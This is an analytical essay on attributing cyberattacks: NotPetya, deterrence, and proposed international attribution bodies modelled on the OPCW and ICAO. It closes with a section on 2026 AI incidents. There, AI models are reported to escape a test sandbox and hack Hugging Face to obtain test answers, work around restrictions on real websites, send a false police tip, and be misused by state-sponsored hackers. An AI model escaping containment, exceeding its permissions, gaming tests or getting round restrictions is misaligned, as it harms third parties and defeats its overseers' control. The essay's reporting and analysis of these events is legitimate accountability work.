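In *Cyber legalism*, Kello (2021) argues that the West has a "punishment problem". Western leaders describe cyberattacks as grave threats but respond too weakly to make attackers reconsider. After Russia hacked the Democratic National Committee, President Obama expelled diplomats and imposed narrow financial sanctions. An adviser to President Macron warned in 2017 that France was ready to retaliate against Russian cyberattacks, but no punishment followed the leak of Macron's campaign emails.

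Kello blames this partly on Western governments' reliance on international law, which offers few grounds for a strong response to attacks that fall short of war. He calls such hostility "unpeace" because it can do more harm than ordinary peacetime rivalry, even without physical violence. He wants governments to worry less about whether an attack fits existing legal categories and to respond in ways that hurt the attacker's material interests enough to deter further attacks.

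He considers the objection that governments may be punishing attackers secretly. He finds no evidence of this, and argues that secret punishment would do little to deter other states because they would not know about it.

Kello is convincing about incentives. If the GRU gains more from disrupting Ukraine than it loses from a critical statement in London, we shouldn't expect a statement alone to stop it. But he also relies heavily on the fact that attacks continued, which doesn't show how many more there would have been without the Western response. He accepts that deterrence works against cyberattacks serious enough to count as war, so his criticism applies only to less serious ones.

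His remedy has also become harder to apply to Russia. Western governments imposed sweeping sanctions after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, and by 2024 SWP thought those governments had largely exhausted this option against the main attackers. A government can't deter the next cyberattack by threatening a penalty it has already imposed for something else. It could attack Russian networks in return, but that would risk escalation and might also break the law.

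CSIS agrees that naming and shaming is "useless" if a government only makes a statement at home. It wants governments to combine persistent diplomatic pressure with a credible threat of punishment. When Western governments wanted China to stop selling missiles in the 1990s, they raised the subject at every level and every meeting for several years, and privately showed Chinese officials evidence such as satellite images. By comparison, the NotPetya accusers made a single round of statements.

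### What naming costs

A public accusation can reveal how the accuser identified the hackers. Hackers who learn that they are being watched may change their methods or go quiet, so the intelligence agency loses sight of them. A government may even expose a group that an ally's agency is still watching. Occasionally, hackers reveal more about themselves as they rush to clean up, which helps the accuser.

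Hackers may also improve after being exposed. Columbia SIPA found that all the groups that kept operating after exposure became more capable over time, though they might have done so anyway. APT29 used news of its own exposure as bait in new phishing emails. In *Disclosure Does Little to Dissuade Cyber Spies*, Lemos quotes an analyst at the defence company BAE Systems who said that disclosures still cost attackers money but have less impact than they used to.

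Retaliation is another risk. In Zero Day's *Unmasking China's State Hackers*, the former US Navy officer Joe Slowik worried about publicly identifying individual hackers. Some people feared that China would do the same to Americans, and it has since publicly named three alleged NSA agents. Slowik added that an accuser could expose the wrong person.

Naming can also weaken the norm it is meant to support. A government that condemns an attack and then does little about it shows everyone that the rule exists but that breaking it has few consequences. Egloff and Smeets report that some analysts believe Iran expanded its online influence operations partly because the publicity about Russia's had shown what was possible. But silence can also make an attack seem acceptable, especially if everyone already knows about it. NotPetya had stopped ports and factories in many countries, so the accusers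 could hardly have kept it quiet. A government that finds spies in its own network has more choice about whether to speak, because it may be the only victim that knows.

### When silence is better

Egloff and Smeets argue that more public attribution is not always better. They advise governments to decide what they want from naming before an attack happens, then consider four things in each case: the intelligence, the severity of the attack, the political situation and what the government can do afterwards. They don't turn these into a score because the same fact can matter differently to different governments.

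Their framework favours silence, or a private complaint, in several situations:

- The accuser isn't sure who was responsible, or the hackers' link to the state is loose.
- Going public would cost the accuser a valuable source, or it could learn more by continuing to watch.
- The accuser wants to establish a norm, but its own agencies do the same thing.
- The attackers want the attention. If Islamic State briefly took down a British government website, a public accusation might only make it look more dangerous.
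- An accusation would disrupt negotiations or prejudice a criminal trial.

Edwards, Furnas and colleagues (2017) reach a related conclusion with a game-theoretic model. In the model, the victim's best choice depends partly on how much it knows and how vulnerable the attacker is, and sometimes that choice is to tolerate the attack.

The Dutch handled the GRU's attempt to hack the chemical weapons watchdog in 2018 much as the framework recommends. They had caught four officers in a car with their equipment, so they could show passports and a taxi receipt from a GRU barracks without exposing a secret source. They waited almost six months, which gave them time to line up support from other governments. But Egloff and Smeets think it was a poor case for setting a norm, because the United States had hacked the United Nations. They think the public attribution made more sense as a way to disrupt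 the GRU and push back against Russia.

By the same criteria, the governments had good reason to name Russia over NotPetya. The damage was enormous, and the most confident accusers blamed a Russian state agency. The governments could also use the accusation to build a coalition and condemn a kind of attack that they presumably didn't want to carry out themselves. They had less reason to expect the accusation to deter Russia or disrupt the GRU's work.

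A private complaint can sometimes do more than a public one. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on rules to stop their ships and aircraft from dangerously harassing each other at sea. Officers raised incidents through naval attachés and reviewed them at annual meetings, which made it easier to correct a reckless captain without a public quarrel. Incidents became rare, according to a chapter in Levite and colleagues. But both navies wanted to avoid deadly collisions, whereas Russia may have wanted the damage that NotPetya did to Ukraine.

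## Would an international body make better findings?

An international body could probably persuade more undecided governments than the NotPetya accusers did, because it could publish its reasoning and would not be an ally of the victim. It would still struggle to prove that hackers work for a particular state, since that evidence usually comes from intelligence agencies. No such body exists for cyberattacks, but international organisations for chemical weapons and civil aviation have both blamed governments for attacks that those governments denied.

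### Four proposals

The most detailed plan came from RAND, an American research organisation. *Stateless Attribution* (Davis, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2017) proposed a consortium of independent experts with no governments among its members. Microsoft, which paid for the research, had suggested in 2016 a body that would include government experts, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. A year later, Microsoft's *An attribution organization to strengthen trust online* called for a non-governmental body instead, although Microsoft's president, Smith (2017), was still asking for "a public-private group" that April.

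In *Trust and Attribution in Cyberspace* (2018), written for the Swiss foundation ICT4Peace, Droz and Stauffacher preferred a network of organisations that would review one another's work. In 2020 Shany and Schmitt argued for an international mechanism but left most of its design open.

| Proposal | Who would sit on it | What evidence it would see | What standard it would apply |
|---|---|---|---|
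| Davis and colleagues | 20 to 40 experts from companies, universities and research organisations | The victim's network data, plus whatever others volunteered | No fixed threshold, but a stated level of confidence |
| Microsoft, 2017 version | Mainly experts in digital forensics; governments could contribute but not veto | Data that technology companies agreed to share | None set, but outside experts would have to confirm the findings |
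| Droz and Stauffacher | Governments, companies, universities and civil society groups | Whatever each member had; rules for confidential material undecided | Ideally proof beyond reasonable doubt, with analysis that others could repeat |
| Shany and Schmitt | Officials, private experts or both | Undecided, though it might include secret intelligence | Undecided |

None of these bodies could bind a state, so governments would decide for themselves whether to believe a finding and what to do about it. Davis and colleagues would not even let their consortium refer a case to the International Court of Justice, because people might take a referral as a recommendation to prosecute.

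Their consortium would act only when a victim asked. It would choose its cases much as the US Supreme Court does, where the votes of four of the nine justices are enough to accept a case. A small team would do most of the forensic work, and other members would look for flaws in it. The people and governments concerned could respond before the consortium published its evidence and any dissenting opinions.

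This would have fixed several weaknesses of the February 2018 accusations. Readers would have known how many people had investigated and whether any of them disagreed, and Russia could have answered specific claims.

Davis and colleagues exclude governments from the consortium because governments withhold evidence, make accusations for political reasons and would steer it away from their own operations. They accept that the consortium would therefore have little secret intelligence, and say that when it could not reach a conclusion, it should announce that government intelligence was needed.

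NotPetya would probably have been such a case, because the published technical evidence did not show who employed the hackers. If Britain had shared its secret evidence with the consortium, the consortium would have had to either publish it, which Britain was very unlikely to allow, or ask the public to trust its finding without seeing the evidence, as Britain did.

The ICT4Peace network would better address the problem of governments repeating one another's conclusions, because its members would analyse an attack separately before comparing results. But one planted clue could still mislead them all, so the reviewers would have to check the analysts' reasoning and look for evidence they had missed. Droz and Stauffacher leave open who would join the network and pay for it.

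### Who would use it?

Shany and Schmitt held workshops with officials, academics and industry executives, and concluded that governments with strong cyber capabilities had little interest in an international body. Those governments can already investigate attacks, find allies and retaliate. Some also fear that such a body would clarify the law, and that clearer rules would restrict their own operations while their adversaries ignored them.

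They identify three more likely users:

- countries that are vulnerable to cyberattacks but can't investigate them well or get others to respond
- governments that want many others to join an accusation
- organisations that impose sanctions, such as the EU, whose courts may ask to see evidence

The EU could have used an international body when it sanctioned Unit 74455 in 2020. But the countries that most need such a body have the least intelligence to share with it, so it would still depend on intelligence from the powerful states that don't want it.

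So far the proposals have produced only the CyberPeace Institute, which Microsoft, Mastercard and the Hewlett Foundation set up in 2019. Shany and Schmitt say it supplies information to help others attribute attacks.

### The case for many investigators

In *Decentralized Cyberattack Attribution*, Eichensehr argues that the current mix of governments, companies and research groups attributing attacks has underrated advantages. She doesn't oppose an international body, but wants all of them to keep working alongside it.

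Private groups can attribute attacks faster than a single international body, which might wait for its most hesitant member. The security company CrowdStrike blamed Russia for hacking the Democratic National Committee months before the US government did. Private groups also investigate cases that governments avoid. In 2016, for example, Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, accused the United Arab Emirates of spying on a human rights activist.

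Her most important argument is that findings are more credible when they can come from several investigators. A researcher who distrusts Washington may believe a detailed company report, and a government may believe a country that was not itself attacked. Companies also have a commercial reason to expose one another's mistakes. If one investigator turns out to be biased or wrong, the public can still rely on others.

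Eichensehr concedes that this system has risks. A company may publish an accusation at a bad moment for diplomacy. Governments also sometimes supply companies with information, which makes it unclear who is really making the accusation. She cites a report that the US government gave Mandiant some of the information in the company's 2013 study of Chinese hackers.

Davis and colleagues are more critical of the present system. Investigators use different methods and confidence scales, and the inconsistent results can help attackers hide. Shany and Schmitt add that a small country has to rely on findings from an ally or a company, which others can dismiss as politically biased or driven by profit. They also suggest that a central body could, over time, reduce reliance on so many separate investigators.

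The cross-checking that Eichensehr values can also be weaker than it looks. According to Davis and colleagues, CrowdStrike shared its data on the Democratic National Committee hack with other companies and several US intelligence agencies. Those that confirmed its conclusion could have caught errors in its reasoning, but they may have relied partly on the same evidence.

A central body could check existing investigations without replacing them. Under Microsoft's 2016 plan, governments and companies could have submitted their evidence for expert review. Reviewing evidence would cost less than investigating every attack from scratch, and would show which accusations had held up under outside scrutiny. But it would work only if accusers were willing to hand over their evidence, and no government has accepted a legal duty to disclose it.

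### How the chemical weapons organisation named Syria

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty banning these weapons, used to work with the UN to investigate who was behind chemical attacks in Syria. According to Arms Control Today's *OPCW Blames Syria for 2017 Attacks*, the joint team blamed the Syrian government for four of the six attacks it examined, and Russia then vetoed the renewal of the team's mandate in the Security Council in 2017.

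OPCW members got round the veto in June 2018 by voting 82 to 24, more than the two-thirds they needed, for a British proposal to let the organisation assign blame itself (DW's *OPCW can now assign blame for chemical attacks* (2018)). They based this power on treaty articles that let the members' conference take decisions on any matter within the treaty and review whether states comply (OPCW's *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use* (2018)). Russia had no veto there, but its delegate expressed "categorical disagreement" and objected to politicising the organisation (Kalamanov's *Statement by Mr G.V. Kalamanov* (2018)).

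The OPCW created an Investigation and Identification Team, which could not take instructions from any government. Its staff and supporting experts came from 13 countries, none of them a permanent member of the Security Council, according to the OPCW's *Work of the Investigation and Identification Team* (2019). The team could examine chemical traces, munitions and aircraft flight paths. The Chemical Weapons Convention also obliged every member state to cooperate with it.

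Syria repeatedly refused, as the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported. The investigators still interviewed 20 witnesses in five countries. In April 2020 they concluded that there were "reasonable grounds to believe" that the Syrian air force had carried out three chemical attacks on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017.

This standard is well below proof beyond reasonable doubt. The OPCW (2020) also said that the team was not a judicial body and could not make final findings that a state had broken the treaty.

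Like Britain over NotPetya, the OPCW investigators had to infer the role of those in charge. They could not establish who had given the orders, but reasoned that attacks of "such strategic nature" must have come from senior military commanders, according to remarks published by the OPCW (2020). But the team published its evidence about the attacks themselves, which Britain did not do, so others could judge how far that evidence fell short of showing who ordered them.

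The team left governments to decide the consequences. In July 2020 the OPCW's Executive Council voted 29 to 3 to act on the report, with Russia, China and Iran against and nine members abstaining (TRT World's *Chemical weapons watchdog to take action on Syria sarin attacks*). In April 2021 the full membership suspended Syria's voting rights, a penalty it had never used before.

President Assad's government fell in December 2024, and the new authorities have cooperated with the OPCW. Together they found a cache of chemical weapons that Assad's government had never declared (Arab News, *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria*, 2026). Syria regained its OPCW voting rights in July 2026 (Euronews, *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights*, 2026), and by September it had destroyed at least 42 aerial bombs (Al-Monitor, *Syria destroys 42 bombs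 in chemical stockpile purge*, 2026).

The cache supports the OPCW members' claim in 2018 that Syria had hidden part of its arsenal, but it doesn't show who attacked Ltamenah. In *Syria submits 100,000 documents on deposed regime's chemical program*, Jeles (2026) reported for the Syrian state news agency that Syria has handed over roughly 100,000 documents on the old chemical programme. These may provide better evidence. If they include military orders, investigators could check the team's conclusions against the accused government's own records. Investigators can't do this for NotPetya unless Russia opens the GRU's files.

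### How the civil aviation organisation ruled against Russia

On 17 July 2014 a missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine and killed all 298 people on board. Russia denied responsibility. In March 2022 Australia and the Netherlands took Russia to the Council of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for air travel.

They could do this because all three countries had joined the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation. The treaty bars states from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight, and it lets the Council decide disputes about what the treaty requires. Russia argued that the Council had no jurisdiction, lost, and walked out in June 2024. On 12 May 2025 the Council found that Russia had failed to meet its obligations under international air law. The Council had never before decided the merits of a dispute between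 member states.

The Council named a state and said which obligation it had broken, whereas the OPCW team could not make a final finding of that kind. But the Council's decision was a vote by representatives of 36 governments, who may vote for political reasons, rather than a court judgment. The Council also did not have to investigate the crash itself, because it drew on years of criminal investigation. Davis and colleagues describe how a Dutch-led team had already published technical evidence pointing to Russian units, and how Bellingcat, a group that works from public sources, had strengthened it. In 2022, a Dutch court had also tried three men in their absence and convicted them of murder.

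Russia appealed to the International Court of Justice in September 2025, as the Chicago Convention allows. No treaty on cyberattacks gave Ukraine a similar route over NotPetya.

### What cyber lacks

| | Chemical weapons team | Civil aviation Council | Cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | A binding treaty ban | A binding treaty duty | Voluntary norms, and general law whose application states dispute |
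| Mandate to make findings | A two-thirds vote of the members | The treaty itself | None |
| Access to evidence | A treaty duty to cooperate, which Syria ignored | Evidence from the states in the dispute | Whatever victims, companies and governments choose to share |
| Could the accused block a finding? | No | No | Yes, in a UN forum that works by consensus |

Syria and Russia both refused to cooperate, but neither could prevent a finding because the investigators had witnesses, wreckage or chemical traces that the accused did not control. NotPetya also left plenty of evidence in Ukraine, whose government would probably have shared it. An international team could have used this evidence to show how the attack worked, but the evidence of who ordered it was mostly in Russia or in the files of foreign intelligence agencies.

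Inspections would not close this gap. Inspectors can look for the factories and radioactive material that nuclear weapons need, but Droz and Stauffacher point out that a handful of people in a room can launch a large cyberattack. A treaty would at least give investigators a binding rule and a mandate, but Davis and colleagues report that the US government and others had said they would not support a treaty to ban or control cyber weapons.

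### Where the UN forum stands

The UN working group on cyber security, which was open to all member states, ended in July 2025 by agreeing on a permanent successor, the Global Mechanism. Governments use it to discuss threats, norms and international law, and to help one another improve their defences. It has no power to investigate a cyberattack or name the state responsible, and it takes decisions by consensus, so a state could block any finding against itself.

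In 2023 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, recommended a more ambitious step, an independent international mechanism to hold states accountable for malicious cyber activity. Governments did not include one in the new forum.

Some of the resistance to an international body comes from the governments that make most of the accusations. NATO leaders declared in 2018 that attribution was "a sovereign national prerogative", in a text quoted by Shany and Schmitt. The EU has taken much the same view. An international body could reject these governments' accusations or investigate their own operations.

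*Whodunit in Cyberspace* (Kuehn, Decker and Rauhut, 2023) also describes Russian and Chinese complaints about Western accusations. Both countries would probably still oppose a cyber body that could make findings by majority vote, even though their complaints might seem a good reason to want a neutral investigator. Russia vetoed the renewal of the joint team on Syria, and both countries voted against acting on the findings of its successor.

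The forum could still play a more modest role by helping states find common ground on attribution and exchange practices. A group of UN experts that included all five permanent members of the Security Council suggested in 2021 that future UN work could do this. The forum could also try to write the shared standard of evidence that, as Kuehn and colleagues note, states still lack. The standard might cover how accusers should express their confidence and what they should disclose. Each government would still judge its own case, but others could hold it to an agreed standard.

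## How has responsibility for AI incidents been established so far?

In most of the recent AI incidents described here, the company that made the AI told the public who was responsible. Governments commented later, if at all, and mostly relied on the company's disclosures. For wartime strikes, the evidence is instead in the wreckage or in the attacking military's files. Governments have also jointly accused Russian state-sponsored actors of using AI for propaganda, but they did not say that Russia had broken a rule about AI.

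### The Hugging Face intrusions

In mid-July 2026, security monitoring at Hugging Face, which runs an online platform where developers share AI models and datasets, flagged a break-in. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the intruder had spread through several internal computer clusters over a weekend, stolen credentials and opened a limited set of internal datasets. The company had a log of more than 17,000 events and could tell that the intruder was an AI agent, a program that plans and carries out a series of actions by itself. It reported the break-in to law enforcement.

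But the company didn't know whose agent it was or which AI model it ran on. The company thought the attacker might have bypassed a commercial model's safety rules, or used a freely downloadable model that had none. In both cases, it assumed that someone had attacked it on purpose.

On 21 July, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced that its own models were responsible (OpenAI, 2026). It had been testing how well they could hack, with some of their safeguards turned off, in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. The models got out and broke into Hugging Face to look for the test answers. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other was a research model that OpenAI had never intended to release.

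OpenAI discovered its role in the attack almost by accident. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on a talk the company gave in August, reports that OpenAI's security team noticed suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July. The next day, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials that the models had found. It realised that it was the source of the attack only when it learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them because the intruder had used them.

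Neither company could have explained the incident alone. Hugging Face knew what the intruder had done but couldn't tell from its log where the intruder came from. OpenAI had the records that could identify its models, but for several days it didn't know they had attacked anyone. If OpenAI had not contacted Hugging Face, Hugging Face might still be looking for a criminal gang or a foreign intelligence service.

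OpenAI's account changed as it investigated. Its July announcement described the test environment as "highly isolated". On 26 August, OpenAI disclosed in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that in late May one of its teams had seen an agent use forbidden internet access. The managers who dealt with a related security problem in early July had not understood how serious the May incident was. OpenAI also now said that the research model had done most of the damage, while GPT-5.6 Sol had reproduced one of the attacks and copied private test data into a public dataset.

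Outsiders could hardly have discovered any of this without OpenAI's records. They had been pressing for more detail since July, when Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were demanding it and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had avoided answering journalists' questions. OpenAI asked the security company CrowdStrike to help check its findings. Two AI safety research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the models' behaviour and published a separate report on the same day as OpenAI's.

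No government allowed this much outside checking of its case over NotPetya, although the reviewers still depended on OpenAI for access. The central claim is also easy to believe because it damaged the company that made it. The International Court of Justice gave extra weight to officials' statements in the Nicaragua case for the same reason. This is a weaker reason to trust the rest of the account, because a company that admits to an accident may still play down its negligence or play up how capable its models are.

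### Who endorsed OpenAI's account?

The US federal government said little at first. On 23 July, Combs (2026) reported in *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* that the FBI had declined to comment. Revell (2026) reported in *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face* that the White House was monitoring the incident.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, had already added the break-in to its public database of AI incidents. But the OECD's entry, *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026), carries a notice that the database does not represent the official views of the OECD or its members, so the entry is not a finding by any government.

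American states were much more direct. On 3 August a coalition of 15 of them demanded answers from OpenAI and blamed the company for a "complete lack of oversight and transparency", according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). Three weeks later the Alabama Attorney General (2026), a member of the coalition, subpoenaed the company.

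The states' joint blaming of OpenAI resembles the joint attribution of NotPetya to Russia in 2018, including the use of shared wording. Iowa and Alabama both wrote that OpenAI had "unleashed" an experimental model "without reasonable controls or oversight". The states had presumably learned what happened mainly from OpenAI, so their agreement adds little to the evidence. Alabama used its legal power to demand information only after it had joined the others in blaming the company.

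OpenAI had admitted that its models carried out the hack, so the dispute was about which rule the company had broken. The obvious candidate was SB 53, California's AI safety law, which requires developers to report certain serious incidents. But the state said the hack did not meet the law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, thought the governor should not have vetoed his broader original bill. OpenAI also wanted California to strengthen SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

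Federal law was no clearer. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, described lawmakers and lawyers debating whether to use the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, consumer protection rules or a new law. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is the main US law against hacking, and it mostly punishes people who break into computers intentionally. It fits this case poorly because OpenAI says no human directed its models to attack Hugging Face.

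Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI in September and called its leaders' decisions "reckless" (Kapko, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*, 2026). In October, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed that it had subpoenaed both OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. Hugging Face said it would not take legal action for now, but its chief executive wanted some way to hold companies accountable for such mistakes, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *When Rogue AI Launches a Cyberattack, Who Is Legally Responsible?* (2026).

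California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI (CBS News, *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*). He then sued the company on 16 November, according to LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* (2026). Bonta alleges that OpenAI's AI agents lacked "the safeguards and monitoring necessary" to keep users safe (quoted in Bonk, 2026, *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*).

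California can bring OpenAI before a court because the company is based in the state and can't refuse the court's jurisdiction. A judge may therefore examine the evidence after hearing both sides, which never happened with the accusation against Russia. Nobody needed to show that the United States was responsible under international law, which would have been hard because OpenAI is a private company and there is no sign that the government directed or controlled its tests.

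### Spying with the help of Claude

In November 2025 Anthropic accused hackers sponsored by the Chinese state of using Claude to spy on about 30 organisations around the world. It reported in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* that it had noticed suspicious use of Claude in mid-September, and that the hackers had pretended to be doing legitimate security tests. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work, and said a few of the attempted break-ins succeeded.

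Anthropic had evidence that nobody had for NotPetya, because it could read the instructions the hackers had given to Claude. Such records can show what the hackers wanted and how they went about it, but not necessarily who employs them, since spies can sign up for an AI service under false names. Anthropic said it had "high confidence" that the Chinese state was behind the group, but didn't publish its evidence. It also left out technical traces that other security firms could have looked for, which some researchers criticised.

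In 2017, ESET named only a hacking group and left it to governments to accuse a state. Anthropic named a state, China, but disclosed less evidence than ESET had. It did not accuse China of breaking international law, and no government published its own attribution alongside Anthropic's report. China's foreign ministry responded that China opposes hacking and acts against it under the law. Undecided governments had little evidence beyond the word of an American company.

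Anthropic has since described other cases, including a spying campaign against more than 20 government and defence organisations in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, which it reported in September 2026 (Otto, 2026, *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*). The attacker's behaviour matched that of the Russian group APT29, also called Midnight Blizzard. This claim is weaker than the one against China, because other hackers could behave in the same way.

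According to Otto, the company also warned that "sophistication has stopped being a reliable signal" of who is behind an operation. Two Chinese undergraduates used Claude to find more than a dozen possible new software flaws in a month. A lone activist with stolen access to AI services attacked political parties in Europe. A few years ago, investigators might have attributed either operation to a well-funded agency.

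This weakens the kind of argument Britain made about NotPetya in 2018, when the NCSC pointed to the attackers' planning and technical capability, which at the time ruled out most amateurs. If the same attack happened now, investigators would have to rely more on other evidence, such as intercepted messages or a long record of the group's earlier attacks.

### Claude on police and government websites

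Sometimes the victim doesn't notice the incident. On 9 October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies, while the company was testing the model or using it internally. In most of these cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic described the cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* and called their impact minimal, but it cut off live internet access for all of its internal tests.

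In July, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. Anthropic took about two months to detect and report the incident, a delay the police called "unacceptable", according to Fortune and The Business Times.

The police accepted Anthropic's account of who had sent the tip, much as the American states accepted OpenAI's. Hugging Face had found its intruder before OpenAI came forward, but the police had no particular reason to look into a message marked as spam. If Anthropic had not gone through its own records, the police would probably never have learned that an AI had written the message. Other companies may have similar incidents in their records that they haven't found or haven't disclosed, so nobody knows how common such incidents are.

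### A drone strike in Zaporizhzhia

In July 2026 a Russian drone hit a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. Ukrainian investigators and experts examined the wreckage and concluded that people had programmed the drone to fly to the area, but that software on board had picked the target. The New York Times reported their findings, and *The world must establish red lines for autonomous AI weapons* (2026), an opinion piece in Help Net Security, summarises them.

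The investigators' two main clues were that the drone carried an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer that is good at recognising objects in images, and that it had no parts that would have let a pilot steer it remotely. Together these suggest that no human chose the target in the final moments.

That is a reasonable inference, but the hardware alone can't prove it. The computer might only have been comparing the camera's view with a map to navigate to a location that someone had entered before take-off. To rule this out, investigators would need to recover the drone's software and flight instructions. The crash may have destroyed those, and Russia is unlikely to share its own copies. Ukraine is also at war with Russia and has an interest in presenting Russian weapons as indiscriminate.

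Everyone could see what NotPetya had done, and the dispute was about who had sent it. Here the drone was Russian, and the uncertainty is about what the AI did, which may not matter much for holding Russia responsible. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (Nayak, Malik and colleagues, 2026) argues that a state is responsible for a weapon its own military uses, whether a human or a machine chose the target. The paper is about cyberattacks, but it relies on a rule on state organs that applies equally to drones.

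Whether a drone chose its own target matters more for convicting an individual, because it is harder to prove that an officer deliberately attacked civilians if the officer only sent the drone to the area. The law of armed conflict already forbids deliberate attacks on civilians, but Help Net Security points out that it has no specific shared standards for weapons that choose their own targets. So Ukraine can accuse Russia of an unlawful attack on civilians, but it can't cite an agreed rule on autonomous weapons.

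Nayak and colleagues also looked at eleven cyber operations that others had attributed to states. They found that technical attribution was fairly strong, but legal consequences and compensation were almost absent. This fits what happened after NotPetya. The findings are less informative about AI, because the researchers included any cyber weapon that chooses its own targets and actions, such as Stuxnet, a 2010 computer worm that long predates today's AI models.

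### The school in Minab

A strike during the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. American forces were using Maven, a targeting system from the software company Palantir that includes AI, which helped them hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* cites press reports in which US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. By 26 November the Pentagon had not released its findings on the strike.

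AI has a different role in each of these three explanations, and all three could be true at once. If an old database still listed the school as a military site, people might have made the same mistake without any AI. If commanders ignored a warning that the target was wrong, the failure was mostly human. AI matters most if the system proposed the target and the people in charge approved it without checking properly, perhaps because they had so many others to approve that day.

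Statements from the companies involved have not settled the question. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India, but Palantir has an obvious interest in saying so. Maven reportedly used Claude at the time. In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web. Even if a human approved the strike, we still wouldn't know who or what suggested the target.

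OpenAI could eventually work out what its models had done to Hugging Face because it had run the tests and had the records. The US military holds the records that would show how the school in Minab became a target. Missile fragments can identify the weapon, but not why it was aimed at the school. Unless the Pentagon publishes its findings, outsiders have to rely on anonymous officials, much as they did when the CIA's conclusion about NotPetya leaked in January 2018.

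### Have governments jointly accused a state of misusing AI?

In the clearest example, American, Dutch and Canadian agencies published a joint advisory in July 2024 about a Russian propaganda operation. The advisory, the FBI's *State-Sponsored Russian Media Leverages Meliorator Software for Foreign Malign Influence Activity* (2024), accuses "Russian state-sponsored actors" of using software that the agencies describe as AI-enhanced. Affiliates of RT, a Russian state-sponsored media organisation, used it to create large numbers of fake users on the social network X and spread disinformation through them.

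The Justice Department supported the accusation by unsealing affidavits the same day, and the advisory lists internet addresses and other technical traces. This gave outsiders more to check than the NotPetya statements had. But the coalition was small. Of the seven countries the operation had targeted, only the United States and the Netherlands signed. Canada, which was not listed as a target, also signed.

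The agencies did not hold the Russian state responsible. "State-sponsored" has the same weakness here as it did in Australia's statement about NotPetya. The advisory doesn't mention Russia's FSB, but CSIS's *A Russian Bot Farm Used AI to Lie to Americans. What Now?* reports that an FSB officer set up the organisation that ran the operation, which is a stronger link to the state.

AI was also a minor part of the complaint. The agencies objected to covert propaganda, and they would presumably have objected just as much if people had written every fake profile by hand. They said that the software used AI to make profile pictures, with help from a tool called Faker. Programmers normally use Faker to fill test databases with made-up names and addresses, which requires no AI, so it's hard to tell how much AI was involved. The agencies cited no international rule and asked social media companies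 to get better at spotting fake accounts.

A more recent accusation concerns AI much more directly, but the United States made it alone. In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and the FBI accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of copying American AI models through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. NSA's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) calls for a coordinated response that includes allied nations, but no allied agency signed it.

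The three agencies wrote that the companies had acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". This is even further from legal attribution than "state-sponsored", because a government can know what a company is doing without ordering it. The rules the agencies cited were the American companies' own terms of use. Much of the evidence must also have come from those American companies, which see the suspicious requests and compete with the firms they accuse. Anthropic reported the same week that accounts linked to Alibaba had sent Claude nearly three million requests a day at their peak.

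### The cases compared

| Case | Who noticed | Who held the evidence | Who named whom | Did a government endorse the account? | Which rule did anyone cite? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face intrusions, July 2026 | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Both companies; only OpenAI could identify the models | OpenAI named its own models | Yes, 15 US states; California sued | SB 53 didn't cover it; lawyers disagree about federal law |
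| Spying with Claude, 2025 | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic named a Chinese state-sponsored group | None alongside the report | No international rule |
| Claude's false police tip, July 2026 | Anthropic, about two months later | Anthropic | Anthropic named its own model | Philadelphia police accepted it and criticised the delay | None reported |
| Drone strike in Zaporizhzhia, July 2026 | Ukrainian investigators | Ukraine has the wreckage; Russia has the software and flight plans | Ukrainian investigators said that AI on a Russian drone chose the target | Only Ukraine's investigators | The general ban on attacking civilians; no specific rule on autonomous weapons |
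| School strike in Minab, 2026 | The deaths were public; AI's role emerged from press reports | The US military | Unnamed US officials partly blamed reliance on AI | No; the Pentagon had published no findings by 26 November | None on AI |
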